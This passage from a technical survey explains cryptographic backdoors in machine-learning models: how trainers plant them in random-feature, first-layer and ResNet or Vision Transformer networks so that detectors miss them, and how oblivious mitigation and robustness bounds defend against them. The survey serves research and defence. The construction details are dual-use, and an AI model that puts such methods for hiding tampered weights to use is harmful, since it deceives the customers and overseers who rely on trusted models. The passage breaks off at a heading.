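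The values of $g\cdot k$ would follow a bell curve in an honest model, but in the tampered one they cluster in narrow bands around the half-integers, which anyone who knew $k$ could easily see. Detecting the bands without $k$ is a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. An efficient solution would also give an efficient quantum method for finding short vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that finding these vectors is hard even for quantum computers. However, if the model has enough hidden units, a defender with unlimited computing power could try every direction until the bands appeared, so this backdoor is only computationally undetectable.

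*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) builds the attack with two standard Python libraries, showing that it doesn't need specialist tools. Statistical tests in the paper found no difference between backdoored and clean models, but these were general-purpose tests, so the case for undetectability still rests on the proof.

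Undetectable backdoors also limit what anyone can certify about a model from an untrusted trainer. Suppose a training method always produced classifiers with no adversarial examples. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an undetectable backdoor for that method would produce a model in which every input has an adversarial example, yet no efficient test could distinguish that model from a robust one. An efficient checker that never approves a backdoored model would therefore have to reject almost every honestly trained model too.

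### A backdoor that no test can find

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) construct a backdoor that even a defender with unlimited computing power cannot detect. They also point out that people without the key to the random-feature backdoor can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the backdoor provides.

Their own backdoor doesn't flip a classification. It lets the trainer change any input while leaving the model's output almost the same, which could create false matches in a system that compares images. The theorem covers networks that meet three conditions:

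- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of random Gaussian numbers, turning $n$ input numbers into a smaller number $m$. Training never changes this layer.
- The later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances very much.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Suppose the inputs are greyscale pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, so $n = 10{,}000$, and the first layer reduces them to $m = 100$ numbers. The trainer chooses a secret list $z$ of 10,000 entries, each $+1$ or $-1$ at random. Multiplying an ordinary row of random weights by $z$, entry by entry, and adding the results gives a total of around 100 in size. The trainer adjusts each row to make this total almost zero, which changes each weight by only about 0.01, while the weights themselves are around 1. Adding $z$ to any picture then barely affects the first layer's output, so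 the later layers produce nearly the same result as before.

This partly answers AISI's question about inserting backdoors with less special structure. The network can have many layers and doesn't need cosines, but its first layer must be random and stay fixed during training.

#### Why an exhaustive search doesn't help

A defender with unlimited time could find $z$ by trying all $2^{10{,}000}$ possible lists, but the same search would also succeed on an honest model. Even if the trainer makes every sum smaller than $2\times10^{-28}$, an honest matrix has on average about $10^{30}$ lists that do equally well, because there are so many to choose from. Finding such a list is therefore no evidence of tampering, and nothing distinguishes the planted list from the others.

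Tampering does leave a slight trace. Because the trainer chooses the list first and then a matrix to fit it, a matrix with twice as many working lists is twice as likely to come up. If every matrix had the same number of working lists, tampered and honest models would have identical distributions. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that the number varies little when $m$ is much smaller than $n$. The total variation distance is therefore at most of order

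$$\sqrt{m/n},$$

up to logarithmic factors, or around 0.1 in the example.

They also give a simple test that comes close to this limit by adding up the squares of all the weights in the first layer. The total averages 1,000,000 for an honest matrix and 999,900 for a tampered one. But it typically varies by about 1,400 between matrices, so the test is right only 51.4% of the time.

The bound applies to a single model. If a trainer had tampered with either all or none of 1,000 such models, a tester who added up their totals would guess correctly about 87% of the time.

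#### What the secret list is worth

The trainer benefits because nobody else can efficiently find a list nearly as good as $z$. In the example, the best known efficient method gets the sums down to around 10, leaving constants aside. Bogdanov and colleagues define the backdoor's strength by comparing how close together the trainer can bring two outputs with how close anyone else can efficiently bring them. They proved that this ratio is at least of order

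$$\frac{2^{n/m}}{\beta\sqrt{nm}},$$

up to smaller factors, where $\beta$ measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. With $\beta = 1$, the strength in the example is about $10^{27}$. More compression makes the backdoor both stronger and harder to detect.

It would be considerably weaker in real networks. Leaky ReLU, which is commonly applied between layers, can shrink some distances a hundredfold at its default setting, so four layers could shrink them by a factor of $10^8$. Developers also usually store weights to about seven significant digits or fewer, and the rounding errors would keep the sums far above $10^{-28}$. But rounding wouldn't make the tampering easier to detect.

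The backdoor's strength depends on lattice problems being hard, but its undetectability doesn't. If those problems turned out to be easy, other people might also find suitable lists, in honest models as well as tampered ones. The trainer would lose the advantage, but nobody could tell that the trainer had tampered. For random features, however, undetectability does depend on lattice problems being hard.

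The Quantum Insider's *Amazon Researcher Claims Quantum Algorithm Could Challenge PQC Foundations* reports that Daniel R. Simon of Amazon Web Services has proposed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, which earlier work connected to several hard lattice problems. The work is early and still needs validation, but if correct, it could weaken the lattice assumptions behind both backdoors.

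The condition on the later layers matters only for the backdoor's strength. If those layers discarded information, anyone might find inputs that they fail to distinguish. The condition excludes ordinary classifiers, which reduce an image to a few class scores, but allows embedding models, which turn each input into a list of numbers so that similar inputs get similar lists.

A trainer could also use this method to prove ownership of a model by revealing $z$. Anyone could check the claim by running the model on $z$ and on a list of zeros.

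### The Fashion-MNIST demonstration

Bogdanov and colleagues tried the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. They trained an embedding model, and a simple classifier using its output was right about 89% of the time. They then added an enlarged copy of $z$ to a picture of an ankle boot. The model placed the altered picture much closer to the original than it placed another picture of an ankle boot. To leave room for the change in pixel values, they had to make the pictures greyer, which reduced accuracy to about 86.5%.

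The demonstration confirms that the mechanism works, but the network is too small for the undetectability theorem to guarantee much. With $n = 784$ and $m = 256$, $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 0.57, and adding up the squared weights would identify tampering correctly about 58% of the time. An honest first layer of this size almost certainly has no list that brings every sum below a tenth of its usual size. If the trainer planted such a list, a searcher with unlimited computing power could find it and know that it was planted. Bogdanov and colleagues did not estimate the total variation distance for this network.

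They also tested how hard the secret list is to find, using single layers with $n = 100$. The best results from three search methods were at least 100 million times larger than the planted one. These backdoors were also too strong for the theorem to cover, but Bogdanov and colleagues think they may still be computationally undetectable.

### Extensions to modern image classifiers

Two papers from May 2026 show how to plant backdoors in ResNet and Vision Transformer networks, which are widely used for images, but these backdoors are undetectable only in weaker senses. Both papers build on another construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, in which the weights vary slightly more than usual along a secret direction that involves only a few coordinates. Spectral filtering is meant to find this extra variance, but here chance variation in other directions can hide it.

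Detecting the secret direction is called the sparse PCA problem. It is presumed to be hard because the planted clique problem is presumed to be hard. That problem is to detect a group of mutual acquaintances hidden in a large random network of people. Someone with unlimited computing power could do this, because groups of that size almost never arise by chance.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, start with a finished classifier. They search for a faint pattern that, when added to a picture, produces a signal along a secret direction. They then alter the classifier's final layers to carry this signal through to the attacker's chosen class, and add random noise to the altered weights as cover. Across three datasets, the results were as follows:

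| Network | Triggered images classified as the attacker wanted | Accuracy lost on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 75.0–99.5% | 5.9–7.9 points |
| ResNet-18 | 60.8–93.5% | 7.0–9.1 points |
| Vision Transformer | 70.8–99.6% | 0.2–1.4 points |

Three existing detectors did little better than guessing. The proof of undetectability compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original with only the noise added. Choudhary and colleagues consider this fair because the noise hardly changes the model's answers, so a sound detector should accept the noisy copy. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object that such noisy weights don't occur naturally. A defender might reasonably reject any model that shows signs of added noise.

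The backdoored version of ResNet-18 was also less accurate than the noisy copy, at 78.3% against 86.8% on CIFAR-10, so measuring accuracy would usually be enough to tell them apart. The theorem concerns what happens as the layers become very wide, and it doesn't seem to describe this network.

Eggen and colleagues build a backdoor by amplifying a direction that the network already uses to distinguish two classes. Their triggers changed the classification as intended in 85% to 100% of cases, but the same triggers also worked on clean models in 0% to 96% of cases. The backdoor raised the success rate from 0% to 89% in one test on blood cells, but only from 96% to 100% in one on tissue images.

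This backdoor is only conjectured to be undetectable. The direction isn't random, so a detector could estimate it. But Eggen and colleagues argue that ordinary training produces similar patterns, so a detector would raise too many false alarms.

Researchers have also used obfuscation to extend undetectable backdoors to language models. Bogdanov and colleagues say that this method is far from practical and that even models without a backdoor must contain obfuscated circuits.

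### Controlling the random numbers

For the models these theorems cover, a customer can't establish by inspection that the trainer was honest. One alternative is to make the model's answers safe without detecting the backdoor, which the next section covers. Another is to take control of the random numbers used in training.

This is easy for the backdoor by Bogdanov and colleagues, because training never changes the first layer. The customer can generate the random matrix, give it to the trainer, and check that the finished model contains it unaltered. The trainer would then have to find a suitable list for the customer's matrix, which is hard if lattice problems are hard. A trainer with unlimited computing power could still find one, so the protection is only computational.

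Checking the random starting values is harder when training changes them, because the customer can no longer compare them with the finished model. The trainer would have to prove that the whole training run followed the agreed procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers, the trainer could prove that they were drawn properly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, could generate them together.

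Such a proof takes the trainer considerably more work than the training. It also requires the customer to specify the training procedure, so it suits a customer who is only renting computing power. It doesn't help one who relies on the trainer's expertise, or one who downloads a model that somebody may have altered after training.

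## Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A customer who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to get safe answers from it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved this for some kinds of data in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. Their method queries the supplied model and combines the answers so that the attacker's choices have almost no effect on the result. They compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. The defender's computation is efficient, and the proofs put no limit on the attacker's computing power, so a backdoor that no test can find is no harder to remove than an obvious one. Goldwasser and one co-author, Vaikuntanathan, also helped construct the signature and random-feature backdoors in the previous section.

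### Correcting a faulty calculator

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds and subtracts two-digit numbers and keeps only the last two digits, so that 58 + 64 gives 22. It is wrong on a random 15% of questions, and nobody knows which. To find 27 + 58, a user can do the following:

1. Pick a random number, such as 64.
2. Ask the program for 27 + 64, which is 91, and for 58 − 64, which is 94 because −6 wraps round.
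3. Ask for 91 + 94, which gives 85.

The random number cancels out. If each of the three answers is wrong at most 15% of the time, all three are right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this about 540 times with fresh random numbers and taking the majority answer is enough for 99% confidence.

An attacker wouldn't spread the errors at random, though. This procedure always starts by asking for 27 plus something, so an attacker could defeat it by corrupting only the sums that begin with 27, which are 1% of all additions. The procedure can withstand an attacker only if each query, taken on its own, is a uniformly random input, whatever the target is.

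Computer scientists call a function randomly self-reducible if its value at any target can be worked out from its values at such random inputs. An example is multiplication by 7, again keeping two digits, because

$$f(x)=f(x+r)-f(r).$$

For $x = 27$ and $r = 64$, the program should return 37 for 91 and 48 for 64. The difference is −11, which wraps round to 89, the last two digits of 7 × 27. Even if the attacker corrupts any 15% of inputs, including 27 itself, both answers will still be right at least 70% of the time.

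### What counts as removing a backdoor

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as any malicious way of choosing among the many models that can have a low error rate on the same task. This covers triggers, but also a tax-screening model that always approves returns from people on a secret list. The definition applies whether the attacker poisoned data, edited weights or rigged the random numbers.

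A mitigator is a procedure that can query the supplied model and may also draw honest labelled examples. It is secure if its output is essentially the same whether or not the supplied model had a backdoor. More precisely, there must be a benign distribution of models that depends only on the honest data. For any sufficiently accurate model the attacker supplies, the mitigator's output must be accurate and follow this distribution almost exactly. In the strictest version, the total variation distance between the output's distribution and the benign one must be negligible.

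This doesn't guarantee a correct answer on every input. A clean loan model may still misjudge some applicants, but the attacker can't choose which ones. Christiano and colleagues' defender instead had to work out whether the honest model would have given the same answer. Their attacker chose the distribution of inputs, and the trigger was random. Here the attacker chooses the target input but can't influence the distribution. This is closer to the bank example, where a dishonest firm decides which applications to alter but not who applies for loans.

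A defender with enough labelled data could always discard the supplied model and train a new one, so mitigation is useful only if it takes fewer resources than retraining. Global mitigation produces a whole clean model, while local mitigation computes a clean answer for one input at a time, which can take far fewer resources.

### Replacing the whole model

The global method applies to inputs made of $n$ yes-or-no features, coded as +1 and −1, with every combination equally likely. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the features. For example, a majority vote among three features is

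$$\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2+\tfrac12x_3-\tfrac12x_1x_2x_3.$$

A function is Fourier-heavy with threshold $\tau$ if every weight is either zero or at least $\tau$ in size. The majority vote has $\tau = 1/2$. If the true labels are close to a function of this kind, the defender can proceed as follows:

1. Query the supplied model to find the parities with large weights. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which comes from cryptography, does this without trying all $2^n$ parities. Its list includes every parity with a weight of at least $2\tau/3$ and none with a weight below $\tau/2$.
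2. Discard the supplied model, and estimate the weight of each listed parity from honest labelled examples.
3. Add up the weighted parities to get the new model.

The attacker can influence only the list, but every sufficiently accurate model produces the same list. The theorem requires the supplied model's mean squared error to be at most $(\tau/6)^2$, which keeps each weight within $\tau/3$ of its true value. In the majority example, a true weight of 0.5 can fall only to 0.33, and a true weight of zero can rise only to 0.17.

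Mitigation can take far less computation than training. For example, the standard algorithm for learning a decision tree of depth 10 on 1,024 features from random examples takes around $10^{30}$ steps. Its running time grows like $n^{\log n}$, and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for learning such functions, whereas the mitigator runs in polynomial time.

However, $\tau$ is 1/512 for these trees, so the theorem covers a supplied classifier only if it is wrong on at most one input in 38 million. To be 95% sure of that, a defender would have to check about 113 million labelled examples without finding a mistake.

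### Correcting one answer

The local methods are for models that output a number, such as a price. Suppose the true price is close to a linear function of $n$ input numbers, and the inputs are spread uniformly over a known convex region, such as a ball. Adding the answers at a random point $u$ and at $x^*-u$, where $x^*$ is the target, doesn't work here because $x^*-u$ may lie outside the region. The attacker can also work out where $x^*-u$ is likely to fall and corrupt the model there.

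Goldwasser and colleagues instead query two random points that lie on a line with the target. Suppose the model outputs 190 at a point 0.9 units from the target and 160 at a point 0.6 units away in the same direction. A straight line through these values gives 100 at the target. In general, if the answers at distances $r$ and $r'$ are $y$ and $y'$, the estimate is

$$\frac{r\,y'-r'\,y}{r-r'}.$$

Each point also has to be uniformly distributed over the region. The defender picks the first point uniformly and draws a line from the target through it to the region's edge. The defender then picks the second point on this line, at distance $r$ from the target with probability density proportional to $r^{n-1}$, which puts almost all of the points near the edge. Picking it uniformly along the line would put too many points near the target. If the target is the centre of a 100-dimensional ball, half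 of the points picked that way would fall within half the radius, a region that contains only one part in $10^{30}$ of the ball's volume. An attacker could corrupt all of that inner region without measurably reducing the model's accuracy.

The defender repeats this with many pairs, discards those whose points are too close together, and takes the median of the estimates. With 3,200 pairs, the chance of missing the promised precision is below 0.02%, however many inputs the function has. The method needs no labelled examples and tolerates arbitrary answers on up to 1% of inputs.

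The drawback is a loss of precision. With 100 inputs, the two points are typically only about 1% of the line's length apart, so extrapolating to the target magnifies small errors about a hundredfold. To guarantee an answer within \$1,000, the theorem requires the supplied model to be within 50 cents of the true label on at least 99% of inputs. Fitting a linear function of 100 inputs from scratch also takes only on the order of 100 labelled examples, so the method is mainly useful when labelled examples are very scarce or the number of inputs is huge.

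#### Polynomials

The same approach works for polynomials of degree $d$, using $d+1$ points on the line instead of two. The potential saving is larger, since a cubic function of 100 inputs has 176,851 coefficients to learn, while each estimate of a single answer takes four queries.

But the loss of precision is much greater. Even for a quadratic function of 10 inputs, the theorem requires the supplied model to be about 41 million times as precise as the corrected answer.

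Some of this loss is unavoidable if the corrected answer has to be close to the true function everywhere. Goldwasser and colleagues compare a function that is zero everywhere with one that equals 1 at the centre of a ball and falls to zero at the edge. With 1,000 inputs and degree 4, the second function is below 0.001 on all but about one in ten million points. A model that always outputs zero closely approximates both functions, so we can't tell from its answers whether the value at the centre should be 0 or 1.

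#### Removing bias with a mean of medians

The basic linear method keeps the answer within a band around the true value, but the attacker can control where in the band it falls. If the band extends \$1,000 either side, a dishonest firm could make one customer's valuation \$900 too high.

An improved version prevents this if the noise in the true labels is symmetric and the attacker doesn't control it. The defender draws honest labelled examples and measures how far the supplied model's answers are from the labels. This shows how much bias the attacker has added to the estimates, and the defender subtracts it. Each correction comes from a different pair of points than the estimate it corrects, which makes the corrected estimates symmetric around the true value.

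The defender then combines the estimates with a mean of medians. For example, 10,000 estimates could be split into 100 batches of 100, and the final answer would be the average of the 100 batch medians. Taking medians first removes the extreme values that an attacker can cause. Averaging the medians can then cancel errors that would remain in a single median. If half of the estimates were 1 too high and half were 1 too low, the median of all of them would usually be off by 1, but the errors in the batch medians would average out to nearly zero.

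The more common median of means reverses the two steps, and it fails here. If a third of the estimates are wildly wrong, even a batch of two has a 5/9 chance of containing at least one of them. Most of the batch averages are then wrong, which makes their median wrong too.

The theorem also guarantees that errors grow more slowly than in the basic method when $n$ is large enough, but the formula in the proof implies that the stated rate applies only when $n$ exceeds about $10^{51}$. The practical benefit is that the attacker can't shift the average answer, although they can still make individual answers more variable.

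### Why noise around the input isn't enough

Random smoothing, which a later section covers, also queries a model several times. It adds random noise to the input each time and takes the most common answer. This can protect against adversarial examples because the model usually gives the right answer for most points near the input.

An attacker who controls the model can make it wrong on every point near a chosen target. When inputs have many dimensions, these points are a negligible share of all inputs, so the model's measured accuracy hardly changes. Every noisy copy of the target then gets the attacker's answer, so taking a vote across the copies doesn't help. Goldwasser and colleagues note that an attacker can also do this by poisoning the data used in honest training.

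Oblivious defence avoids the problem because it spreads its queries over the whole input space. According to lecture notes from MIT (2026), an attacker would have to make the model noticeably less accurate overall to change the answer for even one target.

### Why the data must have known structure

No mitigator can work for every distribution of data and also be faster than training. Goldwasser and colleagues derive this from a 2009 theorem by Feldman, which is proved as follows. Suppose such a mitigator existed, and somebody had a large random sample of labelled examples but no model. They could treat the sample as the whole population and run the mitigator on it, using the known labels to answer its queries. The resulting model would be accurate on the sample, and therefore on the real population. The mitigator would then be a way of learning from random examples, so it couldn't be faster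 than the fastest way of doing that.

This argument doesn't apply to a mitigator that relies on uniformly distributed inputs, because a finite sample is far from uniform. This is one reason all the constructions assume uniform inputs.

The labels also need structure. If each label were an independent coin toss, the model's answers on some inputs would provide no information about the labels of other inputs, and querying the model would be no more useful than collecting a similar number of random labelled examples.

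The defender can check the supplied model's accuracy on honest examples, but generally has to assume the structure of the data. That is a strong assumption for the systems people use, because photographs and loan applications aren't uniformly distributed, and no known formula gives the correct label of one photograph from the labels of a few random ones.

### Attempts to extend the idea

Nobody seems to have applied oblivious defence to a trained neural network or a language model yet. Kaneko calls it the natural option for defenders who can't obtain examples of the trigger, but doesn't test it.

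The closest follow-up, *Learning Randomized Reductions* (Erata, Paradise and colleagues, 2024), automates the search for self-reductions, which experts previously had to derive by hand. Its method samples a function at related random points and uses regression to look for equations that connect the values. The search found self-reductions for 43 of 80 functions from science and machine learning when it used a fixed set of query patterns, and for 64 when the language model Claude Opus 4.1 could propose new ones.

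One of the functions was the sigmoid $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, which many neural networks use to turn a number into a value between 0 and 1. If $a=\sigma(x+r)$ and $b=\sigma(r)$, then

$$\sigma(x)=\frac{a(1-b)}{a+b-2ab}.$$

This could correct a faulty implementation of the sigmoid, but not a backdoor in the weights of a network that uses it. The formula also has the same problem as the simple trick for linear functions, because $x+r$ can fall outside the range where the implementation is known to be accurate.

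Other researchers are trying to remove backdoors from real networks by changing the networks themselves. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task* (2025), which studies large vision models, notes that existing methods rely on resource-intensive fine-tuning and can make a model worse at unrelated tasks. Fine-tuning also doesn't guarantee that the resulting model is independent of what the attacker did.

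To protect a language model in this way, a defender would need to infer the right answer to a prompt from the model's answers to random, ordinary prompts. Paraphrasing the prompt wouldn't be enough, because an attacker could plant a backdoor that responds to its meaning, just as they can corrupt a model's answers on all the images close to a given one. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest looking for more kinds of structure common in real data, and using the model's architecture and weights, since all of their current methods use only its answers.

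## Proved limits on attacks made through a model's inputs

Attackers can exploit even an honestly trained model by choosing its inputs. Some of the errors they cause are unavoidable, because changing an input can destroy the information a classifier needs. A defender could in principle avoid the other errors, but only with enough computing power.

### When classes overlap

Suppose an attacker may change each picture slightly before a classifier sees it. If a picture of a 3 and a picture of a 7 are close enough, the attacker can turn both into the same picture, and every classifier then gets at least one of them wrong. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, turned this observation into an exact formula for two equally common classes. They pair each example of one class with an example of the other, so that the attacker can merge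 as many pairs as possible. If $C$ is the share of pairs that the attacker still can't merge, the lowest error that any classifier can achieve is

$$\frac{1-C}{2}.$$

$C$ is an optimal transport cost, which measures how hard it is to turn one distribution into another. If the attacker can't change anything, $C$ equals the total variation distance between the classes. The formula doesn't limit anyone's computing power.

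For example, a measurement might follow a bell curve centred at −1 for one class and at +1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier uses the sign of the measurement, and without an attacker it is wrong 16% of the time. An attacker who can shift each measurement by 0.5 towards the other class in effect moves the centres to −0.5 and +0.5, which raises the minimum error to 31%. With a shift of 1, the two curves coincide, so the minimum error is 50%.

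With several measurements, the best classifier can depend on the size of the attack. Suppose the defender also has 100 weaker, independent measurements, centred at −0.2 and +0.2 and with the same standard deviation. The best classifier using all 101 is wrong only 1.3% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every measurement by 0.2 makes the weak ones useless and raises the lowest possible error to 21%. A classifier has to ignore the weak measurements to achieve that, and it then gets 16% wrong when nobody attacks. The classifier that uses all 101 would get 36% wrong under attack.

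#### Bounds for real images

Bhagoji and colleagues also computed the bound for pairs of classes from three image datasets, using 2,000 training images per class. Networks trained on attacked images did worse than the bound, and the gap grew with the size of the attack. On CIFAR-10, training failed once the attacker could move an image by more than 1.5 units of Euclidean distance, although the best possible classifier would still do much better than guessing. The bound was uninformative for attackers who can change every pixel by a small amount, because the classes were so far apart.

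A bound computed from a sample tends to be too low, because a classifier can fit the sampled images better than new ones. A bound of zero on 4,000 images therefore doesn't prove that a robust classifier exists for all images of that kind.

With more than two classes, the best possible accuracy depends on more than which pairs of inputs the attacker can merge. Given three equally common inputs from different classes, a classifier can still be right half the time if the attacker can merge any two of them but not all three, but only a third of the time if the attacker can merge all three. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) computed bounds that account for this, and found that trained networks fell much further short of the optimum than in the two-class case.

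The minimum error can also change abruptly. In an example from *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026), the attacker has just enough power to move three classes to the same point, which makes the minimum error 2/3. If one class were even slightly further away, the attacker couldn't merge it with the others and the minimum would drop to 1/3. Small inaccuracies in the data could therefore make a computed bound badly wrong.

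*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends the method to cross-entropy, the measure of error that developers usually train classifiers to minimise. Its bounds cover every possible classifier, so developers can use them as a benchmark for any network. Certificates, discussed in later sections, instead concern the predictions of one particular model.

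### Robust classifiers that are too hard to find

If the classes barely overlap, something else must explain why trained networks fail. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible explanations: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers haven't found the right algorithm yet.

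They argued against the second possibility with a counting proof. If at least one of $N$ candidate classifiers is robust, the number of examples needed to find a good one grows only with $\log N$. With $2^{1000}$ candidates and a target error of 5%, that is roughly 14,000 examples, ignoring constant factors. But the learner in the proof has to score all $2^{1000}$ candidates.

They also constructed a task in which the obstacle is computation. A simple linear classifier is easy to learn, but small changes to the inputs defeat it. Another classifier withstands large changes, and a modest number of examples contains enough information to identify it. This classifier uses hidden directions along which the two classes are well separated, although many of the classes' averages match those of random noise. An algorithm that uses the data only through estimated averages, as most learning algorithms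 do, needs exponentially many estimates to find a robust classifier.

That proof doesn't rule out algorithms of other kinds. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, constructed a similar task that is hard for every efficient algorithm under a standard cryptographic assumption. The robust classifier in their task tolerates changes about as large as the inputs.

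Computational hardness can also help the defender. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) uses digital signatures, which Goldwasser and colleagues used to lock a backdoor. Every natural input comes with a signature, and the classifier rejects inputs whose signatures don't match. An attacker who alters an input has to forge a new signature. No efficient attacker can do this, but one with unlimited computing power could try every possible signature until one worked. The classifier therefore has a computational guarantee even though an information-theoretic one is impossible.

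Some classifiers, such as one that reads road signs for a car, can't reject any input. For this case, Garg and colleagues constructed a task and a classifier on which computationally efficient attackers cause almost no errors, while attackers with unlimited computing power reduce it to guessing. Both tasks are artificial, and it remains open whether computational hardness can protect an ordinary image classifier this way.

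### One attack for every defender, or one defence for every attacker

An input designed to fool one model often fools others too. Gluch and colleagues asked when a single attack can work against every defender with a given amount of computing power. Their attacker can send any input, not just a slightly altered one, and the defender can flag inputs as suspicious. They define three terms:

- A transferable attack is one procedure for producing inputs that every defender within the limit often gets wrong and can't tell apart from natural inputs.
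- In an adversarial defence, the defender publishes an accurate model and a rule for flagging inputs, keeping only some private information such as random bits. Against every attacker within the limit, either the model makes few errors or the rule flags the attacker's inputs at a different rate from natural ones.
- In an active defence, the defender also publishes a model and a rule, but can do more computation after the input arrives and before answering.

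A theorem about classification guarantees that at least one of a successful attack and a successful defence always exists if the stronger side has quadratically more computing power. Suppose a task can be learned in about $\sqrt S$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Then either an attacker with about $S$ steps can beat every defender with $\sqrt S$, or a defender with about $S$ steps can withstand every attacker with $\sqrt S$. For example, if the stronger side has a trillion steps, the weaker side has a million. An earlier theorem by Głuch and colleagues left open a third possibility, a watermark that lets developers prove a model is theirs.

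The proof treats the contest as a game:

1. Make a table with a row for every attacker and a column for every defender that uses about $\sqrt S$ steps. Each entry adds the defender's chance of answering correctly to a measure of how well it distinguishes the attacker's inputs from natural ones.
2. The attacker picks a row to make the entry small, and the defender picks a column to make it large. If both can choose at random, von Neumann's minimax theorem gives the game a value that each side can guarantee whatever the other does.
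3. An optimal random choice might involve an enormous number of programs. But a theorem by Lipton and Young shows that a mixture of about $\sqrt S$ programs is nearly as good. Each has about $\sqrt S$ steps, so the whole mixture has about $S$, which is why the proof needs a quadratic gap.
4. If the value is low, the attacker's mixture is a transferable attack.
5. If the value is high, the defender publishes an ordinary trained classifier and secretly tosses a coin to choose what to flag. The rule flags either the inputs that the defender's mixture finds suspicious or those on which the mixture disagrees with the classifier.

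The guarantees are fairly weak. In one version, with a learning error of 1%, the attack makes every defender wrong at least 10% of the time and changes the share of inputs they flag by less than one percentage point. The defence only ensures that an attacker either causes errors less than 25% of the time or changes the share of inputs flagged by at least 0.005 percentage points. If the defence flags 10% of natural inputs, noticing such a change would take on the order of 100 million inputs.

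#### An example of each outcome

One of their tasks has a transferable attack based on public-key encryption, which lets anyone encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key decrypt it. Each input contains a public key, a visible bit and an encrypted bit, and the encrypted bit is the correct label. The two bits always match in natural inputs, so a model can label them correctly by reading the visible bit. The attacker chooses the two bits independently. No efficient defender can distinguish these inputs from natural ones, or predict their labels noticeably better than chance.

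The cut-off filter from the first section, by contrast, can be defended even against attackers with unlimited computing power. Suppose the highest-scoring legitimate message in an honest training set has a suspicion score of 0.62, and the lowest-scoring spam has 0.65. The true cut-off must lie between them, so the filter can be wrong only about messages with scores in that gap. The defender flags all of these, including any sent by an attacker who knows the filter and aims for the gap. Natural mail rarely lands there, so the rule rarely flags it.

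### Questions with many valid answers

The proof for classification relies on each input having only one correct label, so if the mixture and the published classifier disagree, at least one must be wrong. In generative tasks, such as writing text, two different answers can both be valid, so disagreement is not evidence of an error.

Gluch and colleagues constructed a generative task that has neither a transferable attack nor an adversarial defence when the gap in computing power is slightly less than quadratic. The task uses a long chain of calculations in which each step depends on the previous one, so extra processors don't help much. A question gives the state of the chain after $\ell$ steps, with a short proof that the state is correct. A valid answer gives a state at least $\sqrt\ell$ steps further on, also with a proof. Natural questions nearly always come from the first few steps,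 and half of them are encrypted so that the defender can't see how far along the chain they are.

Suppose training takes the defender a trillion steps. The published model can give valid answers only up to around a trillion steps along the chain. An attacker can start with an easy question and keep feeding the model its own answers as new questions. Within about two million rounds, the attacker finds a question that the model gets wrong. The attacker encrypts this question and sends it to the defender, to whom it looks just like an encrypted easy question.

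An active defender can still answer by continuing the chain from the state in the question for about a million more steps. The encryption allows this calculation without revealing the state. This defence works against every attacker with up to about a trillion steps, so no transferable attack exists either.

The comparison requires the published model to use far fewer than a million steps per answer. If it could run for as long as the active defender, it could contain the same procedure. A second task avoids this objection by basing the defender's advantage on data instead of time. In that task, a defender who trains on $K$ examples gains an advantage by collecting about $\sqrt K$ more after the question arrives, which a published model can't do.

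Gluch and colleagues see this as formal support for experiments by Zaremba and colleagues, in which reasoning models became more robust when given more computing time per question. But the active defence in the proof doesn't use the trained model to answer, so it is more like a separate program than a model given more time. Gluch and colleagues also cite Croce and colleagues, who tested several defences that do extra computation on each input and found that none improved on fixed defences.

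Nobody knows whether generative tasks always have an attack or a defence at a quadratic gap, or whether classification tasks always have one at a smaller gap.

#### Which results need cryptography

The results about active defences rely on several cryptographic tools, while two of the classification results need none:

| Result | Cryptographic assumptions |
|---|---|
| Every learnable classification task has an attack or a defence at a quadratic gap | None |
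| Cut-off filters have a defence against unlimited attackers | None |
| A particular classification task has a transferable attack | Public-key encryption |
| An active defence can win by computing for longer, and a generative task can have neither an attack nor a fixed defence | Identity-based fully homomorphic encryption, incrementally verifiable computation, non-parallelising languages |
| An active defence can win by collecting more data | Identity-based fully homomorphic encryption, unforgeable signatures, zk-SNARKs |

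Fully homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data, and its identity-based form lets people encrypt to a name instead of a separate public key. Incrementally verifiable computation provides a short proof that can be updated after each step of a computation. Non-parallelising languages are problems that can't be solved much faster by adding processors. zk-SNARKs are short proofs that reveal nothing except that a claim is true.

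The first result needs no unproved assumption, but it limits the computing power of both sides, so it isn't an information-theoretic guarantee. Only the defence for cut-off filters holds against every attacker.

### How much each reply gives away

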